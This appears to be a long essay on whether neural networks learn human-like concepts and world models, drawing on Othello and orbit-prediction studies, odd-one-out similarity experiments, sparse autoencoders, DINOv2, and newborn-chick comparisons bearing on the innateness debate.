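In discussing Othello-GPT, *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that a network can use a model of one world without being good at acquiring models of others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate ability, whether a network that predicts well can apply the same underlying model to a new task.

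They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns, with each position expressed as a pair of tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton went further by explaining them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

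where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems other than orbits.

The researchers' "inductive bias probe" examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. It is easiest to explain with Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board:

1. The researchers give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
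2. They train the network further on a small number of games with these labels.
3. They record its predictions for other games.
4. They repeat this with many sets of random labels.

If the network's generalisations depend on the board, it should always make the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for games that lead to different boards. The probe measures both. A network that always predicted 0 would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

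For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues used 100 small datasets whose outputs depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when they used a model given the true state.

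The test of force is a little harsh because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions contain very little information about that part of the formula. But that can't explain why distance disappeared from the formula. People also predicted the paths of thrown stones for thousands of years without Newton's law, so a learner that fails to find it may still have everyday human concepts.

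### Why do the two results differ?

The results differ partly because the researchers used different tests. The edits to Othello-GPT show that information about the board affects the moves it was trained to predict. The inductive bias probe tests whether such information also affects what a network learns next, and Othello networks were among those that did poorly on it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

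A network can pass one test and fail the other. The inductive bias probe is closer to a test of concepts because it checks inference about new cases. But random labels are an unusual training target, and a low score may partly reflect changes to the network from the further training.

The training tasks also require different information. To predict legal moves in Othello, a network must represent the colours of many discs, though not always all of them. Vafa and colleagues found that when a network reconstructed a board incorrectly, the reconstruction often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Their Othello networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. The orbit network could predict positions without representing force, by fitting a curve to the earlier positions and extending it.

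Vafa and colleagues made the problem harder still by the way they presented the orbits. As Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton*, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens for neighbouring intervals started out no more related than any other two, so the network had to learn which places were close together. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

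Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

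A network that sees a long record of positions can continue an elliptical orbit without calculating the acceleration. If it sees only the last few positions, it has too little data to fit an ellipse reliably, so calculating the acceleration becomes the better strategy. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues report that when they limited the network to these recent positions, its activity came to represent the gravitational force.

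Rothschild's observation that deep networks don't recover Newton's laws from the motion of bodies therefore needs qualifying. The three changes aren't specific to gravity and could apply to many other physical systems. But the researchers chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state of a system. They also used simpler data, with a single sun whose gravitational strength never varied. A learner that didn't know which law it was looking for would have had no reason to ignore most of the record, particularly when it could already make excellent predictions from the full record.

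## How closely do the learned concepts match human ones?

A network could represent objects and relations well enough to predict what comes next but still group things differently from people. For example, it might group a lizard with leaves because both are green. To check for such differences, researchers need a test they can give to both people and networks. In one widely used test, the person or network picks the odd one out of three things.

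### From choices to dimensions

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the procedure, in which researchers showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was least similar to the other two. The researchers didn't specify what kind of similarity to use, so the third object supplied the context. For example, a tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

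The standard collection, THINGS, contains 1,854 objects, which can form about a billion different triplets. Researchers have collected 4.7 million human choices, less than half of one percent of the total, and use a simple model to predict the rest. The model gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and none can be negative. The similarity S of two objects is the inner product of their lists. The probability that people pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

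e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).

Here is an invented example with three dimensions:

| | Drink-related | Metallic | Animal-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Frog | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spoon | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The mug and the kettle have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, and neither has anything in common with the frog. The model therefore predicts that 75% of people will leave out the frog. If a spoon replaces the frog, the kettle and the spoon have a similarity of 2, and the predicted share of people who pair the mug with the kettle falls to 42%.

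The program starts with many dimensions and random numbers. It adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. It drops dimensions on which almost all objects have numbers near zero. *VICE* (2022) describes a version that also estimates how uncertain each number is. People then name each dimension after looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions derived from human choices, including "food-related", "red" and "tubular".

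The choices alone don't determine these dimensions. Rotating all the lists together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the blends of size and hue from the earlier example would predict the choices equally well. The fitting method favours one set of axes over another by ruling out negative numbers and encouraging zeros. Tidy dimensions are therefore partly a product of that method, for people as well as for networks.

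### Models that have read what people write

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices from language models and multimodal models and derived 66 dimensions from them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* names the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The dimensions were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Objects clustered in much the same way as in people's judgements. The multimodal models matched people's choices better, according to Xinhua (2025).

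The match is close, but the models learned from human writing, so it is weak evidence about what a learner could find in raw video. The match with the brain also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which larger language models' apparent advantage in matching the brain shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

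Agreement on one task may not extend to others. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of measuring the same concepts, such as listing features and judging similarity within triplets. The similarities implied by GPT-3's triplet choices accounted for 82% of the variation in those derived from people's feature lists, but for less than half when the model had checked the feature lists itself. Its choices therefore agreed better with people's answers than with its own. GPT-3 is now very old and newer models may well be more consistent, but the study shows why a good score on triplets isn't enough to establish a shared concept.

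Models trained on text alone also miss some sensory parts of human concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. As the title indicates, models trained on text alone did not recover the features that depend on the senses and on movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that a language model's representations agreed with people on the odd-one-out task less than people agreed with each other, and diverged from people most clearly on some visual dimensions.

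### What image networks treat as similar

Researchers can work out an odd-one-out choice from an image network's activity, although the network can't make the choice itself. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used activity near the end of VGG-16, a network trained on photographs with category labels. For each set of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar activity and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets and fitted dimensions to the results in the same way as they did for 4.7 million human choices.

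The network needed 70 dimensions and people needed 68. The network's similarities and the people's had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached about 0.80. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each dimension was mainly about how things look or what they are. Most human dimensions were about what things are, such as food or animals. A larger share of the network's dimensions were about appearance or mixed the two.

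Even dimensions that seemed to match human ones could differ from them. The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to some cages and wire mesh. This illustrates the problem Landau and Keren raised, that a correlation can't settle what a state represents. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and found many triplets in which a person and the network left out the same picture, but their choices depended on different dimensions.

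VGG-16 learned from labels, so it isn't strictly a blank-slate learner. However, Barlow Twins, which learned without labels, showed the same bias towards appearance, and CLIP showed a weaker one. The bias might come from how similarity is measured as much as from what the networks learned. An inner product includes all the network's activity, whereas a person who notices that two things are both animals can ignore their colour.

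### Broad kinds and boundaries

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) divided the odd-one-out task into three kinds of judgement. Some triplets contained things from broadly different categories, such as a frog, a kettle and a lorry. Others required fine distinctions within one category. In the rest, two pictures belonged to one category and the third did not, as with two mugs and a bowl. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

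| Judgement | Networks before adjustment | Networks after adjustment | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can exceed the figure for people because the researchers compared it with the majority choice, which is less erratic than any one person's.

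The networks did best on category boundaries, particularly networks trained with category labels or to match pictures with text. But a network trained to classify photographs scored only 36% on broad distinctions, barely better than guessing. Its training rewarded telling a lizard from a snake but not representing both as animals, and it represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best on broad distinctions, at 57%. Learning without labels can therefore produce more human-like broad groupings than learning with them, though the networks also differed in other ways.

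To add the missing structure, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the human choices from THINGS. They began with a large trained network and replaced each of its representations x with

x′ = Wx + b,

choosing W and b to reproduce people's choices, including how uncertain people were. This adjusted network, the "teacher", then supplied answers for ten million triplets of other photographs. The researchers trained a variety of networks to give similar answers, and these are the networks in the table's third column. Their uncertainty also came to match people's hesitation. On broad distinctions, its correlation with response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 beforehand and about 0.5 afterwards.

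The teacher's formula can only stretch, rotate, shift or flatten the representations it receives, so much of the information about broad kinds must already have been there, but with too little weight. The new weights came from choices made by 12,340 people. The experiment therefore suggests that networks can learn much of the information behind human categories from unlabelled images, but don't organise it as people do without human help. The adjusted networks also did better than the originals in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from one labelled picture, so the human arrangement is useful for more than imitating people.

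Multimodal language models have the same problem, even though they also use text. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks, but did clearly worse than the adjusted ones.

Language models also group everyday things roughly as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They automatically grouped each model's representations of the items and compared the groups with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. All of the more than 40 models beat chance, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple methods from the early 2010s that learn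 from which words occur together, did nearly as well, which suggests that rough agreement with human categories is easy to learn from text.

### Good and bad examples

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin as an example of a bird. Shani and colleagues tested whether the models' representations reflect this by measuring how close words like "robin" lie to their category's name, "bird", and comparing the results with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the text-generating models. The layers that separated categories best generally matched people's ratings less well.

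The test may be too harsh, because the distance between two words depends on everything about how people use them, and a model could rank birds correctly when asked without storing that ranking as distances between words. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) instead tested which of two examples a model treated as more natural in an Italian sentence about the category. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, was almost 20% more accurate when people clearly favoured one example than when they had only a slight preference. So models do pick up typicality, though earlier work cited in the study found only moderate correlations with human ratings.

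Shani and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of compression. Good categories are few and simple, but the things inside each one are also alike. The researchers combine these two aims in a score, where lower is better:

(bits needed to say which category a thing is in) + (average squared distance from the centre of its category).

If a learner sorts eight things into two groups of four, the first term is 1 bit. If it sorts them into four pairs, the term rises to 2 bits, but the things in each pair can be closer together. The groups found in the models' representations scored better than human categories. The researchers take this as a sign that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are less efficient but more flexible.

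I would expect much of this difference from the way the groups were made, though.

The distances are measured in a model's own representation, and the grouping method minimizes the spread around each centre. People formed their categories without access to that representation, so their categories could hardly score as well by its standard. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference. Shani and colleagues also found no significant relation between a model's compression score and its results on a broad test of knowledge.

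### Would you still call it that?

A learner that agrees with people about familiar things may still disagree with them about unfamiliar ones. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested this by giving invented names to pictures of 90 things. Some were ordinary, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Others were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, or resembled nothing that exists. An image generator then altered each picture in steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape or changing the texture. Thirty people and five vision-language models rated, from 1 to 7, whether the altered thing could share the original's name.

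Largely the same changes lowered people's and models' ratings. Adding or removing parts had the largest effect, followed by distorting the shape, while changing the colour or background had much less. Children similarly favour shape when they learn new names. But the models extended the names much further than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

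Some of these generous ratings probably come from a tendency to agree. When shown two completely different things, one model, Qwen2-VL, still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. This makes it hard to tell how much too broad the concept itself is.

A second difference is harder to explain by agreeableness. By the last step, people rated the wholly new things two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of established kinds as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler possibility is that people know how much chairs vary but don't know this about an object they have seen only once. Either way, people's caution depends on what they know about a kind, whereas these models' ratings mostly tracked visual similarity. The size of the gap may not hold up, because the models were fairly small or are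 no longer the newest, and 18% of the more elaborate alterations were faulty in a check of 100.

### Concepts that people didn't have

A learner can also have useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could use probes to read many human chess concepts from its activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

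They used positions in which AlphaZero had considered two plans and rejected one. If z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen plan and z⁻ its activity along the rejected one, they searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step of the plans. Such a direction is a candidate for whatever made the chosen plan better. The researchers then discarded most of the candidates. They kept those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

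Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. The study had no group that practised without the solutions, and so few players that it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Still, the result makes it plausible that people can learn some concepts that humans didn't already have. But the researchers had kept only concepts that could be taught to another network, so the result is little evidence about the ones they rejected.

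### Can a network's concepts be listed?

Most of these tests start with human words or human choices of objects. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get a list of concepts from the network itself. If h is the network's activity for some input, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the amount of that feature present. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, but training penalises using more than a few at once:

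loss = ‖h − Σ aₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ aₖ, with every aₖ ≥ 0.

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each input, but also makes its copy of the input less accurate. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and try to name the feature. If it responds to "mug", "teacup" and "tankard", they might call it "drinking vessel".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders learned some features that smaller ones missed, but that others were more specific versions of features in the smaller ones. If a network had one definite set of concepts, a larger autoencoder should find everything a smaller one finds and add what it missed. Many features could also be broken down further, such as one for Einstein that split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

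Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders can learn different features even when they have the same size and training data and differ only in their random starting points. In one case, with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders of different sizes might describe the same concepts at different levels of detail, as people do with "animal", "dog" and "terrier", but that can't easily explain the differences between autoencoders of the same size.

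The features may still correspond to something real in the network, and editing them can change its output in the expected way. But finding a "mug" feature doesn't show that the network treats mugs as a unit, because the preference for few features partly determines how the network is described. The same preference also shapes the results when researchers fit dimensions to odd-one-out choices.

### Good output from disordered parts

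Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce exactly the right output from badly organised internal representations. In what they call a "fractured entangled representation", the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and changing one property disturbs others that should be independent of it.

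One study's main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Given the coordinates of a point, the network outputs its colour. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program bred variations of them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. The trained network drew a nearly identical skull, but changing one of its weights tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

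This proves that the output alone doesn't reveal how a network is organised. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because representing the mouth separately doesn't help a network that has to draw only one skull. It would help a network that had to draw thousands of faces, with mouths open and shut. The Picbreeder networks also had help from people, who chose which pictures to develop over many generations. Those choices may have favoured networks whose pictures varied in sensible ways.

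Some larger networks trained by gradient descent are clearly better organised than the skull network. Lepori and colleagues changed an object's colour inside a vision transformer without disturbing its shape, and Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers that tied people to countries. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these researchers looked for particular structures in particular tasks and would have missed disorder elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network supports the hypothesis better, since it predicted positions almost perfectly but its predictions implied a different force law for each sample of solar systems. No one yet knows how disordered large models are overall, and the disorder probably varies from one concept to another within the same model.

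## How much structure is hidden in a learner that is called blank?

A network that learns "from images alone" still learns from images that people took and selected, using an architecture and a task that people designed. DINOv2 is a good test case because it did well in many of the earlier comparisons, and researchers have removed or varied most of its ingredients, either in DINOv2 itself or in similar networks.

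### What went into DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that divides images into square patches, which builds in an assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues removed this assumption in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (2024) by treating every pixel as a separate item, and their transformers still performed very well. Position codes also help only a little in recognising kinds of thing. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020, they found that leaving out the codes lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4% on a test with five labelled pictures per category. But a network still needs position to tell apart identical objects, such as the red cars that Li and colleagues used.

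The choice of altered views adds more structure. Matching crops of a photograph rewards DINOv2 for ignoring where a mug is and how large it looks. The training program also changes the colours, which rewards it for ignoring colour. In 2020 Ting Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such choices in SimCLR, a related method. A linear classifier trained on the network's representations got 33.1% of photographs right when the network was trained with crops alone, and 56.3% when colour changes were added. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them without representing any shapes. The designers blocked that shortcut by changing the colours.

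A larger dataset can replace much of this help. In 2024, Théo Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 with crops that they neither resized nor recoloured. With enough images, it could still match the best results, so the designers' knowledge about size and colour was useful but not essential. The remaining assumption is that two parts of the same photograph should have similar representations.

Nobody can remove the objective altogether, but small changes to it can have large effects. DINO's teacher network is a slowly changing average of the student. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the student instead, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Leaving out the small crops lowered accuracy only from 76.1% to 72.5%. The objective probably also helps explain why DINOv2 and masked autoencoders differed on one of the tests of object binding.

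The preference for simple solutions is often attributed to gradient descent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) by drawing random weights until one set fit all the training examples. Networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. The preference therefore seems to come largely from the network itself, which is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that it exists before training. Drawing random weights works only for small problems, so nobody can run this test on DINOv2.

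Photographers also help the learner by framing single objects. If a mug fills most of a photograph, two crops will usually both show the mug, whereas two crops of a whole kitchen might show a mug and a window. Senthil Purushwalkam and Abhinav Gupta reported in 2020 that methods of this kind benefit from photographs centred on single objects. Wouter Van Gansbeke and colleagues found in 2021 that one such method also worked surprisingly well on crowded scenes, so this framing helps but isn't necessary.

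The selection of DINOv2's training images is a less obvious source of structure. Maxime Oquab and colleagues started with about 1.2 billion web images and used a program to pick out 142 million that resembled pictures in existing collections, including ImageNet. People had assembled those collections around human categories, so the categories influenced the training data even though the labels did not. When the researchers trained on 142 million randomly chosen images instead, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.3% on ImageNet and more sharply, from 73.9% to 59.4%, on a set of photographs chosen because they fool networks.

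All these percentages also depend on labels, because researchers got them by training a classifier on labelled pictures. A comparison with newborn chicks gives some idea of what happens without labels.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. In a 2013 study by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in white chambers. The only object each chick saw in its first week was a virtual one on a screen, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay close to it. In the second week, Wood showed that object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. The chicks recognised their own object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when the unfamiliar object's image was more similar to what they had seen before. Wood concluded that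 newborn brains have powerful built-in machinery for recognising objects.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether a network could learn the same thing from the same surroundings. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a moving camera would see. They then trained convolutional networks on 10,000 of these images, using five self-supervised methods. To test each network, they trained a linear classifier on its activity to tell the two objects apart, then tested the classifier on viewpoints left out of the classifier's training. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, where chance is 50%. All five methods used the same architecture and images, so the differences came from the methods.

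The architecture also did some of the work, as networks with random weights show:

| Layers | Training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Matching successive frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 | SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 | SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network was correct about three-quarters of the time before it had learned anything. Repeated convolution had built in enough structure about images to make the objects fairly easy to separate. The smallest network started close to chance, so nearly all of its success came from learning.

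A transformer can learn to recognise objects without convolution. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained one to give similar representations to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other. This method needs no artificial crops or colour changes, because the camera's movement supplies the different views. The transformer's recognition score was 7.3 percentage points below that of a convolutional network with the same objective. Another transformer, which learned from the same images by filling in missing patches, scored 15.8 points lower than the first at low resolution and 6.5 points lower at higher resolution.

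The 2024 study concludes that Wood's original claim needs revising, because a general learning mechanism is enough for this task. The chicks' success therefore no longer shows that they must have innate features for recognising objects. But the study doesn't show that chicks learn in the same way as the networks, which had some help that the chicks did not.

The classifier usually trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoints, whereas a chick had seen one object from one range. With labels for only one range, the networks did worse but stayed well above chance. In a test without labels, Pandey and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the first object, then checked whether it made larger errors on the unfamiliar object. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers.

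The difference was small, though. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the published statistics imply that these networks would pick the right object only 55–57% of the time from one image of each object. This is a harder test than the chick's, because a chick can look throughout a 20-minute trial. Even so, the labels evidently contributed a lot to the scores in the table.

The researchers also helped the networks by programming the camera to keep the object in the centre of its view as it crossed the chamber. Real chicks may look at the object most of the time too, but if so, they start with a tendency to look at objects.

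The amount of training is harder to compare. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about three million images in its first week, if it learns from ten a second and sleeps half the time. Their largest training sets had 80,000 images, but the networks went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million views. By this rough measure, the networks weren't much more efficient than the chicks and may have been less efficient.

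Networks did much worse when they had to act. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 312 simulated agents in copies of the same chambers. Each agent received images from a camera on its head and learned to move around. All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37% of the agents did. Of the chicks, 87% recognised the object from new viewpoints, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the original view.

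These agents were rewarded for seeing something new, which is poorly suited to teaching an animal to stay close to something familiar. The gap may reflect their motivation more than their vision, since a network can have features that distinguish two objects even if nothing in its training rewards approaching one of them. But motivation is also part of what a chick starts with.

### An expectation that experience didn't change

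Chicks seem to have stronger expectations about hidden objects. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues first raised eight chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever passed behind anything else. When their object later went behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near that screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen.

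The second experiment tried to teach chicks the opposite of object permanence. For four days, whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw the object reappear normally. When the researchers then left the object hidden, all four chicks raised in this world still went to the screen where it had disappeared, as did the four raised in a normal one.

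A network trained only to predict what comes next would probably learn the switch, because it happened every time. If these chicks had an expectation about where the object was, it can't have been just a summary of what they had seen. But a chick that simply went to the last place it saw the object would behave the same way. The moving screen in the first experiment is some evidence against such a simple rule, but the researchers didn't use it with the chicks raised in the strange world, and there were only four of those chicks.

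Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before birth. But they also cite an earlier study in which chicks developed poorer object permanence after seeing objects move jerkily. So some suitable experience seems necessary, even if a chick doesn't need to see anything disappear and come back. Object recognition can also depend on the kind of input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

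Before birth, waves of activity spread across the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that a brain that learns from these waves could come to expect continuous objects, and that this kind of learning might then largely stop. The expectation would be innate in the sense that it doesn't depend on seeing the world, but the brain would still have learned it from data its own body generated. This is still a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to train networks on simulated waves before giving them the chicks' images.

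### The same few cups

Human infants' experience is biased towards a few objects in each category, although nobody designed it that way. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) describe a diary study in which most of one boy's experience of "ducks" came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To find out whether this was typical, they analysed head-camera images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months, counting how often each individual cup, chair or spoon appeared. On average, the most common object made up 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three made up 78%.

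An infant sees the same few cups many times, upright, upside down and in the sink, while photograph collections usually contain many different cups and few pictures of each. The infant's repeated views give a learner plenty of evidence that one thing can look different from moment to moment, which is useful for representing lasting individuals as well as kinds.

Ramirez and colleagues tested whether this pattern also helps networks learn kinds. They made pairs of small training sets with equal numbers of images. In one set, a few individuals dominated, while in the other all individuals appeared equally often. Three networks all generalised slightly better to new individuals after training on the uneven set, with animal faces and with computer-generated objects. The networks trained with category labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a self-supervised learner would benefit. It does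 suggest that a narrow range of individuals is less of a handicap than it seems.

The researchers caution that they haven't separated the effect of seeing a few things often from the effect of seeing them in varied ways. Still, if the result holds for infants, some of what looks like an innate bias towards the right categories may come from living in one home with the same few objects, such as a favourite cup.

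### Marcus and LeCun

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as "starting *tabula rasa*". Marcus argues that neither AlphaGo Zero nor its successor, AlphaZero, was a blank slate. The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolutional layers, and tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. DeepMind also built into AlphaGo Zero the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, but left this out of AlphaZero because it isn't true of chess.

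DeepMind's results show how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the trained network alone was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, even though the network had used search throughout its training.

AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate, even if built-in machinery such as tree search is allowed, because it was also given knowledge about each game in the form of its rules. Its successor, MuZero, came closer. It still had tree search built in, but it learned its own model of each game for planning its moves. The same design worked for both board games and Atari games, a combination that Marcus had expected to require a wider range of innate machinery.

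At a debate in 2017, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, lasting individuals and the difference between a kind and a particular example of it. By his account, Yann LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. LeCun wants to build in as little as possible, which Marcus finds hard to reconcile with LeCun's 1989 work on convolution, which presented built-in knowledge as the way to make networks generalise better.

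The two positions are compatible if the amount of built-in knowledge a network needs depends on how much data it has. The experiments with DINOv2's altered views support this, since hand-chosen changes of size and colour became unnecessary with enough images. LeCun's 1989 work also suggests that he would accept better generalisation as evidence for building in extra structure.

Marcus accepts experiments that start with a successful system and remove innate structure until it fails. But he thinks success with little structure shows only that little is enough for similar tasks. He would need to see such success across a wide range of tasks before agreeing that his ten items are unnecessary. He also proposes identifying what seems innate in children and animals and testing whether adding it helps machines. He admits that nobody had systematically searched for the innate knowledge that would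 help most across many tasks, which makes his case for innate structure weaker than his criticism of AlphaZero.

### Priors that nobody designed by hand

Some people answer Marcus by saying that evolution is a slow kind of learning. He replies that this makes the word "learning" so broad that it covers both sides of the debate. He is right that calling evolution "learning" doesn't make a newborn animal blank. But the comparison is useful to engineers, because it suggests that a search process could find good starting points without anyone writing them down.

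The size of the genome limits what evolution can pass on. Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most six billion bits. Identifying one of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. If each neuron has 1,000 connections, a full list of the connections would take

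10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore specify most of the wiring through general rules.

This rules out an innate list of connections but not innate concepts, because a short rule can produce a lot of useful wiring. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used small networks to generate the weights of much larger ones. Even with the weights compressed by several orders of magnitude, the larger networks could perform almost as well before any training of their own as fully trained networks. The bottleneck favours abilities that a compact rule can describe, and an expectation that things move as connected wholes might well be one.

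Engineers can also put a prior into a network's starting weights. In *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths generated many simple artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours certain kinds. They then used meta-learning, as Gupta and colleagues later did for "same" and "different", to give a network starting weights that suited all of them. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model does, but it could also learn from millions of words of English.

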